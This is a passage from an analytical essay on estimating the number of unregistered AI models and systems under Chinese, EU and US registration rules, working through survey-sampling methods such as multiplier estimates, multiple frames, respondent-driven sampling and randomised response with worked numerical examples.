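China counts fine-tuned models differently. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city had 201 filed models in January 2026. Developers had built 92 independently and fine-tuned the other 109 from already registered models. Under the EU's rule, most of the 109 would probably not be new models, whoever did the fine-tuning. The city also had 147 registered applications. Depending on the unit, Beijing had roughly 92 models, 201 filings or 348 entries across both registers. Jiemian's *Beijing Adds 17 Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) put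 the city's filings at 296 by 24 August, so the January breakdown is out of date.

The choice of unit also affects the registered share, because companies that fine-tune models may be less diligent about filing than those that build their own. For example, if developers had filed 90 per cent of Beijing's independently built models and 50 per cent of its fine-tuned ones, the registered share would be lower with fine-tuned models included than without them.

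| Type of model | Filed | Invented registered share | Estimated total | Estimated unfiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently built | 92 | 90% | 102 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned | 109 | 50% | 218 | 109 |
| Both | 201 | 63% | 320 | 119 |

If the survey reached only companies that build their own models, it would find that 90 per cent of models had been filed. Dividing all 201 filings by that share would give 223 models, of which 22 were unfiled, when the true number of unfiled models was 119. The researchers could avoid this error by estimating each type separately and adding the results, provided that the survey included enough of both. This requires a breakdown of filings by type, which the city publishes but the national announcements do not give.

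Some entries are hard to classify. In November 2025, a Mercedes-Benz virtual assistant became the first large model from a foreign-invested company in Beijing to pass the national filing. But Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) also mentions that the assistant uses AI generation from Skylark, which belongs to the Chinese company Douyin. Many people would call the assistant an application built on another company's model, and China has a separate register for those.

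It is also unclear how many systems Apple's entry represents. According to Ifeng Tech's *Apple Intelligence Adds Tablet and Laptop Filings* (2026), Apple filed its AI service for phones in July 2026 and added tablets and laptops in November. Alibaba had announced that it would integrate its Qwen model into the service, and Reuters had reported that Apple had trained another model for China with Alibaba's help. If a survey asked Apple how many AI systems it offered in China, the company could say one, for the service, or three, for the kinds of device it runs on. If asked about models, it might say two.

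The survey therefore has to use the registry's unit, even if another would be more interesting. In China, it could ask developers to list their products as they would file them, with a few entries like Apple's as a guide. The total would be the number of filings that ought to exist. Converting that to a number of models would take another step, which would add its own errors.

### Where outsiders have no count

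In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute, or when they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Article 52* of the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for this top tier, while protecting trade secrets. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. The Commission could apply the multiplier method with its own records, but outside researchers lack the registry count, M.

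If the survey asks developers whether they have notified the Commission of a model, M has to be the number of notifications, which may differ from the number of models on a published list. The list would include some models whose developers never notified the Commission, because the Commission can add models it discovers itself. It could also omit some notified models, because a developer can argue that its model passes the threshold but poses no systemic risk.

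Developers may also misunderstand which models the question covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute that triggers notification, as a rough guide to whether something is a general-purpose model at all. A developer who confused the two thresholds might report models that fall between them. None of these would have a notification, so the estimated total would be too high.

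Models still in development are harder to classify. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission, in explaining its enforcement powers, tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission about a model in training if it plans to sell the model in Europe, but may never have to do so for a model of the same size that stays in the laboratory. A survey would have to ask about developers' plans, which independent tallies of large models are unlikely to record.

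The Commission can improve its own count by requesting information from developers. On 24 August 2026 its AI Office sent the first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The replies could show whether the notifications contain duplicates or models that developers have since withdrawn, but they would not reveal developers unknown to the AI Office.

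The EU also plans a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in schools, law enforcement or the management of workers. Companies must register these systems before switching them on. But *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission will not set it up until the second half of 2027. Until then M and P are both zero, so the formula gives no answer.

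Even the start date of the duty to register is disputed. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, this postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Henning notes that the package did not change a separate article on registration, so companies may still have had to register by August 2026. On that reading, companies that have switched on high-risk systems since then without registering them are in breach, although there is no database for them to use. If the duty to register was postponed too, they are not in breach. The start date affects the number of violations but not the number of unregistered systems.

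When the database opens, it will also contain systems that are not high-risk. Cooley reports that a company may decide its system is exempt from the high-risk category, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must still register it through a simplified procedure. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but the EU's legislators refused. Suppose the database has 100 entries, 30 of them for exempt systems, and a survey finds that companies have registered half of their high-risk systems. The correct estimate is 70 divided by 0.5, or 140 high-risk systems, whereas leaving the exempt entries in the count would give 200.

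In the United States, state laws focus on what developers publish or report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report on their own websites for each new model or substantially modified version. Someone who wanted a count for California would have to visit developers' websites and decide which modified versions to treat as new. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that, according to Merits & Tree, builds on legislation in California and New York and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year and report their models' risks to the state. An audit of a developer does not produce a list of its models.

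### An audit of training-data summaries

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) has tried this kind of search in Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL looked for these summaries when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries, and 20 models that should have had one but did not. If each summary covers one model, coverage is 39 out of 59, or about 66 per cent.

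The researchers left out models that have until 2027 to comply with the duty to publish. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these are the models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Counting them as missing would have made compliance look worse than it was.

The 66 per cent figure is still approximate, because it adds a count of documents to a count of models. Google published a single summary for what it called the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones for models within a family. If five of the 39 documents covered three models each, 49 models would have a summary and 20 would not, raising coverage to 71 per cent. AIAL found that many summaries did not make clear which models they covered, so nobody can correct the figure from the documents alone.

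OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is another difficult case because it was released in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. AIAL found a summary for Luna but not for Sol, and gave Sol as an example of a missing summary. It acknowledged that if OpenAI had built Sol from Luna, the law might not require a second summary unless the two differed significantly. AIAL intends to treat such versions as separate models in future audits. That would be reasonable for people who want to know what data went into each version, but it could lower the coverage rate even if no developer changed its behaviour.

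Some of the missing summaries may also exist. The researchers found several only after a long search, some of them by accident. If five of the 20 were online somewhere they had not looked, coverage would be 75 per cent. A registry kept by a regulator avoids this problem because developers send their entries to one place.

AIAL's result comes from a direct audit, in which the researchers looked for summaries, decided which models should have had one and counted the gaps. The multiplier method would need a registered share from a separate survey. The audit's own 66 per cent cannot be used instead, because dividing 39 by 66 per cent gives 59, the number of items the researchers started with. The audit therefore gives no information about models they did not know existed.

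For the models it covers, the audit is better evidence than a multiplier estimate, because it can identify the ones without a summary and anyone can check them. A survey could show whether there are others. Suppose each of the 39 documents covered one model, and a representative survey of models on the European market found that only half had a summary. The estimated total would be 78, and 39 models would lack a summary instead of 20. The audit would have overlooked the other 19, and the survey would have to reach their developers without relying on the audit's list.

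## The survey: reaching developers when no complete list of them exists

A survey needs a sampling frame, the list or procedure from which researchers draw their sample. If they pick names from a list of cloud-computing customers, that list is the frame. Developers not on it cannot be selected, so their systems cannot affect the registered share. The frame coverage, F, is the proportion of all systems that the survey could have reached.

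Suppose a country has 200 AI systems. The survey could reach the developers of 140 of them, and 84 of those systems are registered. The other 60 belong to developers the survey could not reach, who have registered nothing. The regulator would therefore estimate from the survey that 60 per cent of systems are registered, although the true figure is 42 per cent. Dividing the registry count of 84 by 60 per cent gives a total of 140, so the regulator would report 56 unregistered systems when there are 116.

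This happens whenever all the registered systems lie within the frame. The survey covers F × N systems, M of them registered, so the share it estimates is M/(F × N). Dividing M by that share gives:

M ÷ (M/(F × N)) = F × N

The method has estimated the number of systems the survey can reach, and a larger sample only makes that estimate more precise. With a simple random sample of 50 of the 140 reachable systems, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 115 to 165. With 100 systems it narrows to between 128 and 152, and surveying all 140 would give exactly 140.

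The error is smaller if developers outside the frame have registered some of their systems. With P(in) for the registered share inside the frame and P(out) for the share outside it, the estimated total is:

N × (F + (1 − F) × P(out)/P(in))

If 12 of the 60 unreachable systems were registered, the registry count would be 96 and the estimate would rise to 160. If unreachable systems were registered at the same rate as reachable ones, the estimate would be correct however poor the survey's coverage. That seems unlikely for AI, because developers who are hard for a survey to find are probably hard for a regulator to find too.

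A regulator who knew F could divide by it, and 140 divided by 0.7 gives 200. But calculating F requires the total, which the survey is meant to estimate. A regulator who knew only that coverage was between 50 and 90 per cent would have to report between 72 and 196 unregistered systems. It could check how many of the registered systems belong to developers in the frame. A low figure would be a useful warning, but a high one would prove very little, since in the first example all 84 registered systems belong to developers in the frame.

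HIV programmes have had this problem on a large scale. In 2019 countries submitted 130 estimates of the number of men who have sex with men, adding up to 21.5 million. UNAIDS and WHO's *Recommended population size estimates of men who have sex with men* (2020) treats 1 per cent of adult men as the lowest believable figure for any country, which would give 39.6 million. Part of the gap comes from methods that count only the most visible men, and part from causes unrelated to sampling, such as governments submitting the total for a few cities as if it covered the whole country. The agencies could tell the estimates were too low because they had a minimum to compare them with, but no equivalent minimum exists for AI systems.

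### Lists of AI developers

No survey appears to have measured how much of the AI industry any existing list covers. The table therefore gives a judgement of who each list would miss, based on how people get onto it.

| List | Developers it misses | Entries that waste interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Universities, public bodies, individuals, foreign companies | Companies that develop no AI |
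| Cloud providers' customers | Developers with their own hardware, or who rent abroad or through a reseller | Customers running other software |
| Model-sharing sites | Developers who keep their models private | Hobbyists and people who upload copies |
| Authors of AI research | Companies that publish nothing | Researchers whose systems never left the laboratory |
| Job advertisements | Firms that are not hiring, or that hire through friends | Firms that only use other companies' AI |

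The company register is the most complete list of domestic businesses, but surveying from it would be expensive. If one company in 500 develops an AI system, a random sample of 5,000 companies would find about ten developers. Cloud providers could supply a much shorter list, although the regulator would need their cooperation or the legal power to demand the list. Their records should be most useful for finding developers who train large models. A company that builds an application by calling somebody else's model needs little computing power of its own, and might look like any other small customer.

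Model-sharing sites and research papers are the easiest sources to search, but both depend on developers being willing to publish, and anyone avoiding the registry has a reason not to. Combining the two would therefore improve coverage less than combining one of them with job advertisements, which can reveal a secretive company because it still has to recruit engineers. The registry is no use as the only sampling frame, because every system on it is registered and the survey would find a registered share of 100 per cent.

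### Combining overlapping lists

Survey statisticians often use several incomplete lists together. When mobile phones began to replace landlines, for example, polling organisations drew separate samples from each. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, explains how to avoid counting people twice if they are on both lists. The researchers divide the population into those on list A only, those on list B only and those on both, and calculate:

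Total = A only + α × (both, estimated from A) + (1 − α) × (both, estimated from B) + B only

The weight α is normally between 0 and 1. If α is one half, an answer from someone on both lists counts half as much as an answer from someone on only one.

Suppose the 140 reachable systems come from a list of cloud customers and a model-sharing site. Forty are only on the cloud list, and 20 of those are registered. Another 40 are only on the site, and 10 of those are registered. The remaining 60 are on both, and 54 of those are registered, because well-known developers tend to be on every list. If the researchers surveyed both lists completely and added up the answers, they would have 200 answers, 138 of them (69 per cent) from registered systems, which gives an estimated total of 122. Counting each answer about a system on both lists as half an answer brings the share back to 60 per cent and the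 estimate to 140, which still leaves out the 60 systems on neither list.

According to Lohr, the researchers only need to know whether each respondent is also on the other list. They can ask respondents this instead of matching the two lists name by name. Wrong answers cause bias, however. A developer on both lists who forgets an old account on the sharing site would get twice the proper weight. The same principle works for more than two lists, as Lohr (2021) discusses in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, but the researchers then have to find out how many lists each developer is on. *Data-Driven Strategies for Detecting and Sampling Misrepresented Subgroups* (2024) calls this number the multiplicity and concedes that dealing with it can be impractical.

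If the researchers know each respondent's chance of selection, they can also estimate the total from the combined lists, without the registry, by setting every answer to 1 and adding up the weights. This total is a useful check on the multiplier estimate. In the case where 12 of the 60 unreachable systems were registered, the lists would give 140 and the multiplier method 160. The difference would show that some registered systems were outside the frame, but neither figure would show how many unregistered systems were also outside it.

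Lohr's remedy for poor coverage is to add a complete frame, such as a sample of geographic areas, but this is often too expensive for rare groups. A general population survey would include very few statisticians, and Lohr thinks it more practical to add the membership lists of other organisations they might join. If the lists still leave gaps, it may be better to limit the conclusions to the people on them. A regulator could report 56 unregistered systems among cloud customers and users of a particular site, without presenting this as a national figure.

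### Recruiting developers through other developers

HIV researchers usually have no list at all of the people they study, so they often use respondent-driven sampling. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Gile and Handcock, 2009) describes the method. Researchers start with a few people they already know in the population, called seeds. Each seed answers the questionnaire, says how many other members they know, and receives a few coupons to hand out. Anyone who brings a coupon to the survey office can take part and gets more coupons to pass on. Researchers normally pay participants for their answers and for each person they recruit. Each round of recruitment is called a wave, and the survey continues until the sample is large enough.

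Someone with many contacts is more likely to receive a coupon than someone with few. The usual estimator, which Volz and Heckathorn published in 2008, corrects for this by weighting each answer by one over the respondent's number of contacts:

P = Σ(x/d) ÷ Σ(1/d)

d is the number of contacts, and x is 1 if the respondent's system is registered and 0 if not. For developers with several systems, x is the number registered, and the total number of systems replaces the 1 in the second sum.

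In a hypothetical survey, ten developers have one system each. The six who have registered theirs each know 12 other developers, and the four who have not each know four. The unweighted registered share is 60 per cent, so 60 systems on the registry would imply a total of 100. Weighting each developer by one divided by the number of developers they know gives the registered group 6/12, or 0.5, and the unregistered group 4/4, or 1. The registered share falls to 0.5 out of 1.5, or 33 per cent, and the estimated total rises to 180. This estimate depends heavily on how accurately people count their contacts. If the registered developers had said six instead of 12, the weighted share would have been 50 per cent and the total 120.

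The weights are correct only under fairly demanding conditions. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026) lists six. Participants must choose recruits at random from among their contacts, and must report the number of contacts accurately. Acquaintance must be mutual. Everyone in the population must be linked to everyone else, directly or through others. The chains of recruitment must continue long enough, typically six waves or more, that the choice of seeds no longer matters. Finally, the same person must be able to take part more than once. Real surveys do not allow this, but that does little harm if the sample is a small part of the population.

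AI companies would have trouble with most of these. An employee bound by a confidentiality agreement may not be free to discuss unreleased systems, let alone recruit a competitor to do so. Payments that motivate drug users to take part are unlikely to interest a company lawyer. Visokay and colleagues warn that if recruitment chains end early, the sample becomes biased towards the parts of the network where they survived. The people most willing to pass on an invitation might be compliance staff whose companies have registered everything.

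The network may also have gaps. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) points out that a "hermit" with no contacts can enter the sample only as a seed. A bank's internal AI team may know nobody at other developers. Acquaintance is also not always mutual, since the largest laboratories have not heard of every start-up that has heard of them. The survey would need a strict definition of acquaintance, perhaps counting only people who have exchanged messages in the past year.

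Gile and Handcock tested the estimator on simulated populations of 1,000 people, 20 per cent of whom were infected. They drew samples of 500, close to the sizes used in American HIV surveys. When all the seeds were infected, the estimates were biased, and shorter chains increased the bias. When infected people were more inclined to know one another, the variance of the estimates was 3.5 times as high, even with well-chosen seeds. They also found that sampling a large part of the population can cause substantial bias. A country with only 100 developers would have this problem with any sample big enough to be useful. More interviews may also reduce the error more slowly than a regulator would usually expect. *Reducing Seed Bias in Respondent-Driven Sampling by Estimating Block Transition Probabilities* (2018) reports that the variance of this estimator can shrink more slowly than in proportion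 to the sample size.

Visokay and colleagues propose that researchers, rather than participants, choose whom to recruit. Each participant gives the researchers a list of contacts, and the researchers pick from it at random. In a trial with garment workers in Bangladesh, the results for men were closer to an earlier benchmark survey than those from ordinary recruitment, but the women's network was too disconnected to use. Visokay and colleagues recommend the design only for groups with little to hide, because people in stigmatised groups would probably give incomplete lists and asking for them would be unethical. Developers who have broken a registration law also have reason to hide, so the design is probably unsuitable for surveying them.

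Respondent-driven sampling therefore looks most promising for independent developers and small start-ups, who often know each other and may have few confidentiality agreements. It looks least promising for large companies, but those are the easiest to find by other means.

### Sampling at events

A survey can also sample developers where they gather. Félix-Medina, Monjardin and Aceves-Castro (2015), in *Combining link-tracing sampling and cluster sampling*, describe how health researchers do this at bars, clubs and street corners. The researchers list combinations of places and times, choose some at random, and interview people there systematically, such as every fifth person who arrives. For AI developers, the list might consist of conferences, local meetups and hackathons.

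Suppose researchers list 40 meetups and visit ten, where they find 30 developers. If they assign each developer to the one meetup he or she attends most, they can estimate that the 40 meetups have 120 developers in total. The estimate doesn't cover developers who attend no meetups, as Félix-Medina and colleagues emphasise.

With the multiplier method, the resulting error can go in either direction. The estimate can be too high if large companies register their systems diligently but send nobody to local meetups. Suppose a country has 200 systems, and 100 of them belong to people who attend. If 30 of these are registered, along with 80 of the other 100, the registry count is 110. The survey finds a share of 30 per cent, so the estimated total is 110 divided by 0.3, or 367, instead of 200. WHO warns of the same mismatch between venue surveys and clinic records. It advises researchers to use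 records for a short recent period, because people who take part only occasionally may appear in a year's records but are unlikely to be at the venue. The equivalent for AI would be to count only the registered systems whose developers attend meetups, and the regulator would have to find out which systems those are.

Félix-Medina and colleagues try to reach the rest of the population by asking people at the venues to name others. Their model separately estimates how many people the venues cover and how many they miss. In simulations, it did reasonably well only when the researchers sampled more than about half, and its confidence intervals were sensitive to errors in the model. It also assumes that everyone outside the venues has some chance of being named, but the bank's internal team may have none.

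Without a list, nobody knows each developer's chance of selection, but repeating the survey can help researchers estimate it. Vincent and Muthukumarana (2015), in *A New Approach to Inference in Multi-Survey Studies with Unknown Population Size*, estimate these chances from the overlap between several samples. If 20 small developers appeared in one sample and five of them appeared again in the next, a small developer would have roughly a one-in-four chance of selection each time. If large developers had a better chance, the researchers could then give small ones more weight. This assumes that all small developers are equally easy to reach, and repeating the survey will not find those who have no chance of selection.

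### Asking people about systems they know of

Researchers using the network scale-up method ask members of the general public how many people they know in the hidden population, so they do not have to interview that population itself. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2016) gives an example in which the respondents have 100,000 acquaintances between them, of whom 5,000 inject drugs. The basic estimator therefore puts the share of the whole population that injects drugs at 5 per cent. Few people can say how many acquaintances they have, so researchers estimate the number by asking how many people they know in groups of known size, such as widowers or doctors.

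For AI, the registry could be the group of known size. Researchers would ask staff or suppliers how many registered and unregistered systems they knew of. The basic estimator then reduces to:

U = M × (reports of unregistered systems ÷ reports of registered systems)

If the answers contained 300 reports of registered systems and 100 of unregistered ones, a registry count of 60 would imply 20 unregistered systems. This estimate holds even if several people report the same system, provided that each unregistered system is reported as often, on average, as each registered one. If unregistered systems were reported half as often, the true number would be 40.

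Feehan and Salganik explain that members of a hidden population may be reported less often because they may know fewer people, and the people who know them may be unaware that they belong to it. The two effects multiply. If unregistered systems were known to half as many people, and those people recognised only half of them as unregistered, 40 such systems would look like 10. The survey could also overcount unregistered systems if staff repeat rumours about systems that do not exist, or report an exempt system as one that ought to be registered.

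The generalised estimator corrects for low visibility by dividing the total number of reports by the average number of reports about each member of the hidden population. If surveying all of the industry's staff would produce 120 reports of unregistered systems, and each system would appear in three of them on average, there are 40 unregistered systems. In one simulation, the hidden population had 150 members, the survey could reach only half of the general population, and respondents reported only half of their links to the hidden group. The basic estimate averaged about 50, while the generalised one averaged 150.

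Measuring visibility requires a sample from the hidden population. For AI, this would mean asking developers of unregistered systems how many people knew about them. The sample could be small, since the simulations used only 30 respondents from the hidden population. But a regulator who could find a representative group of these developers would already have solved much of the original problem.

Staff and suppliers would each know only part of what the survey needs. An engineer knows which systems an employer runs, but perhaps not whether the legal department has registered them. A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer uses, but not necessarily for how many systems. Compliance lawyers know about registration, but mostly for clients who take it seriously, so their answers would overstate the share of systems that are registered. Confidentiality agreements could prevent all of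 them from answering. WHO notes that people may answer more honestly about others than about themselves, but this advantage largely disappears when employees report an employer's violation.

Scale-up questions may still be worth adding to a survey of AI staff, mainly to detect gaps in the frame. For example, if respondents often mentioned unregistered systems at hospitals and the researchers' lists included no hospitals, the researchers would know to look there next.

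### False answers

Even a survey that reaches everyone can give the wrong registered share. Suppose that 60 of 100 systems are registered and developers falsely report a quarter of the other 40 as registered. The survey finds a share of 70 per cent instead of 60. The estimated total falls from 100 to 86, and the estimated number of unregistered systems falls from 40 to 26. If b is the proportion of unregistered systems that developers report as registered, the survey finds:

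Observed share = P + b × (1 − P)

Honest mistakes can have the opposite effect. If a respondent did not know that the legal department had registered a system, the survey would count it as unregistered. If respondents made this mistake for 10 per cent of registered systems and made no false claims, the observed share would be 54 per cent and the estimated total would be 111. With both kinds of error, the estimate would be 94. The errors partly cancel out in this example, but a regulator has no reason to expect them to do so in a real survey.

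The most direct remedy is to ask for the name of each system and look it up in the registry. This catches both false claims and honest mistakes, but respondents lose their anonymity. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* warns that in stigmatised groups this can badly damage both recruitment and the reliability of the answers. If half of the unregistered developers in the example refused to take part because of the check, the survey would find 60 registered systems for every 20 unregistered ones. The estimated total would then be 80, which is worse than the 86 obtained by accepting the false answers. In this example, the check improves the estimate only if it drives away fewer than about 36 per cent of unregistered developers.

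A gentler version would ask for proof only from developers who say they have registered, so those who admit they have not could remain anonymous. To protect the others too, the survey could use a code like the one that *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* describes for matching telephone numbers. For each digit, the respondent says only whether it is odd or even and whether it is below five. Many numbers share the same code, so it does not identify anyone with certainty, but it also produces false matches that the researchers must estimate and subtract. If a registry gave its 60 systems random numbers, a made-up number would match one of them about 63 per cent of the time with three digits and 7 per cent with five. Researchers would catch more false claims with the longer code, but it would protect honest respondents less. Neither length would stop a developer from copying a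 genuine number from a competitor's website.

### Randomised response

Randomised response gives developers a reason to answer honestly without asking them for proof. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) describes the original design by the statistician Stanley Warner, in which the respondent privately spins a pointer to choose between two opposite questions. For AI, these could be "Is this system registered?" and "Is this system unregistered?" The interviewer hears yes or no but does not know which question the developer is answering.

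If the pointer selects the first question with probability p, the expected share of yes answers is:

λ = pP + (1 − p)(1 − P)

Solving for the registered share gives the estimator, and its variance follows from the variance of λ:

P = (λ − (1 − p))/(2p − 1)

Var(P) = λ(1 − λ)/(n(2p − 1)²)

If p is 0.7 and 54 per cent of the answers are yes, the registered share is (0.54 − 0.3)/0.4, or 60 per cent. If p were 0.5, a yes would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

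With these figures, the added noise makes the variance about 6.5 times that of a direct question, so the regulator would need roughly 650 systems to match the precision of a direct survey of 100. With 100 systems, the standard error of the total would be 21 instead of 8. *New randomized response technique for estimating the population total* (2021) confirms that every version of the method has a higher variance than direct questioning.

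Another version replaces the second question with a harmless one, such as whether a coin came up heads. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) gives the estimator, in which ρ is the chance of getting the sensitive question and μ is the known chance of a yes to the harmless one:

P = (observed share of yes − μ(1 − ρ))/ρ

With a 70 per cent chance of the sensitive question and a fair coin otherwise, the variance is only about twice that of a direct question. But this design protects respondents less, because a no is 5.7 times as likely from the developer of an unregistered system as from the developer of a registered one, compared with 2.3 times under Warner's design. Warner's design with p set to 0.85 would give the same protection and variance. *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) finds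 a similar relationship in a more general design, where the variance falls as the chance of a truthful answer rises.

Whether the method is worthwhile depends on the sample size. If developers falsely reported a quarter of unregistered systems as registered, a direct survey of 100 systems would usually come closer to the true total than Warner's design with p at 0.7, because the design's random noise would add more error than the false answers would. Warner's design would do better above about 200 systems, assuming a simple random sample and fully honest answers under the design. Clustering would raise that threshold. A developer who does not trust the pointer may still give whichever answer looks safer, and a large company would have to spin it separately for every system.

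## Independence: when registered developers are also the easiest to survey

A survey can give the wrong total if registered developers are more likely than others to take part, even if it reaches every kind of developer and all the answers are honest.

The response ratio, θ, is the chance that a registered system appears in the survey divided by the chance that an unregistered one does. Independence means that θ is 1. If each unregistered system has a chance s of appearing, each registered one has a chance of θs. The survey will then contain about θsM registered systems and sU unregistered ones, so the observed registered share is:

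θM/(θM + U)

Dividing M by this share gives the estimated total, and subtracting M leaves the estimated number of unregistered systems:

Estimated N = M + U/θ

Estimated U = U/θ

Suppose a country has 100 systems, 60 of them registered, and θ is 3. The survey finds nine registered systems for every two unregistered ones, so 82 per cent of the systems it finds are registered. Dividing 60 by 0.82 gives an estimated total of 73, which implies 13 unregistered systems when there are actually 40.

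Neither a larger survey nor a better registry would correct this, since with a θ of 3 the regulator misses two-thirds of the unregistered systems whatever the sample size or the registered share. A better registry would also make the error harder to notice. With 950 of 1,000 systems registered, the estimated total would be 967, only 3 per cent too low, but it would include just 17 of the 50 unregistered systems.

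When unregistered systems are easier to survey, the estimate comes out too high. If θ were one half in the country with 100 systems, 43 per cent of the systems in the survey would be registered, and the regulator would report 80 unregistered systems instead of the actual 40. This could happen if large companies registered everything but told their staff not to answer surveys.

It can be hard to tell which way the error goes. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of drug injectors in Brussels that aimed to reach people who had no contact with public services. That should have pushed θ below 1 if treatment records were the list. But treatment centres and syringe exchanges chose the first participants, who then recruited others, and Sun and colleagues think the survey probably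 included too many service users.

### Referrals and common causes

A regulator that is short of survey participants might email the developers on its own registry. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people who pass from one list to another this way "precaptured". They compare this to netting some fish, setting a few aside and adding them to the second catch. Those fish provide no information about how many are still in the water.

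If the survey reaches a proportion p of all systems by itself, and the regulator then refers a proportion q of the registered ones to it, their formulas give:

θ = 1 + q(1 − p)/p

With p at 10 per cent and q at 20 per cent, θ is 2.8. Referrals distort the estimate most in small surveys. If the survey reached 2 per cent of systems by itself, referring 5 per cent of the registered ones would raise θ to about 3.5. The remedy is to record how each developer came to take part and leave out those who came only through the registry.

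The survey can also affect the registry, because an invitation may remind developers of their duty to register. Suppose a survey of ten systems in the same country includes four unregistered ones, and the developers of two of them register before answering. The survey now shows 80 per cent registered and the registry count rises to 62, so the estimate is about 16 unregistered systems when 38 remain. To avoid this, the regulator can take the registry count on a date before the first invitation and ask developers whether their systems were registered on that date.

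Even if neither source influences the other, a third factor may affect both. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* gives an example from Brazil, where upper-middle-class drug users were less likely to enter government treatment programmes and also less likely to join the survey. The two sources therefore overlapped too much, and the multiplier estimate was too low. Company size could bias an estimate of AI systems in the same way. A large developer probably has compliance staff to register its systems and a public affairs office to answer questionnaires, while a two-person start-up has neither.

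Hammond and colleagues mention another cause, which is that both sources may collect their data in the same way. If the registry and survey were both online forms in English, for instance, developers who struggled with one would struggle with the other. Translating the survey or running it by telephone would reduce this problem.

### Estimating each group separately

If the regulator can observe the common cause, it can stratify, which means dividing the population into groups by that cause and applying the multiplier method to each group. In the invented example below, the survey reaches 40 per cent of large developers' systems and 20 per cent of small developers' systems, whether or not they are registered.

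| Developers | Systems | Registered | In the survey | Registered, in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Small | 50 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 30 | 21 |

The combined survey results show 70 per cent of systems registered, which gives an estimated total of 86, with 26 unregistered. When the results are split by developer size, the rate is 90 per cent for large developers and 30 per cent for small ones. Dividing the 45 registered systems from large developers by 0.9 and the 15 from small developers by 0.3 gives the correct total of 50 in each group. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for this kind of analysis, applies the same reasoning to two hospitals whose patient lists become independent once the analysis accounts for location.

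Dividing the survey by a characteristic is only worthwhile if the characteristic affects both registration and the chance of answering, and if the registry records it. If foreign developers answered less often than domestic ones but registered at the same rate, dividing the survey by country would leave smaller samples and remove no bias. It may be more useful to treat universities separately. If they answer surveys readily but seldom register, they push the estimate up, partly hiding the opposite error from company size.

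Stratification doesn't correct for referrals, since the regulator can over-recruit from its registry within every group. It also doesn't correct for causes that nobody has recorded. Suppose that among small developers, the conscientious ones both register and answer surveys, so that θ is 3 within that group. The estimate for small developers would then be 12 unregistered systems instead of 35, and the total across groups would be 17 instead of 40.

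If registration makes no difference to response rates within groups defined by a recorded characteristic, such as size, θ cannot be larger than the highest group's response rate divided by the lowest. In the table this ratio is 2, so a regulator who suspected a θ of 3 would have to look for a cause besides size.

Some groups may also be too small, or have no registered systems. If no hobbyist has registered anything, their registry count and registered share are both zero and the method gives no estimate, even though hobbyists might have many of the unregistered systems. For small groups, Hammond and colleagues tested a model that pulls each group's estimate towards the average of the others. In their simulations it was only slightly more accurate than separate estimates.

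### Why two sources cannot reveal θ

By matching the survey to the registry, a regulator can calculate the fraction of registered systems that took part, which is one of the two fractions needed to calculate θ. The other is the number of unregistered systems in the survey divided by U, the unknown total that the survey is supposed to estimate.

Suppose the registry lists 60 systems, and the survey includes 30 of them and six unregistered ones. Every row of this table fits those figures exactly.

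| θ | Share of unregistered systems in the survey | Unregistered systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 |
| 2 | 25% | 24 |
| 5 | 10% | 60 |
| 10 | 5% | 120 |

The figures set no upper limit on θ, but they rule out a value below 0.5, because the survey would then have had to include more than 100 per cent of the unregistered systems.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) treats this as a missing-data problem. To estimate how many people or systems appear on no list, analysts must assume something about how the unlisted ones relate to the listed ones. They cannot test this assumption with the data, and models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well but give very different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues think analysts should not publish an estimate if they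 cannot justify any assumption from what they know about the sources.

### Reporting a range

That advice is hard to follow for a regulator that has to set an enforcement budget. But it may be able to defend a range for θ even if it cannot defend a single value. Since the method estimates U/θ, multiplying the result by θ gives the true number.

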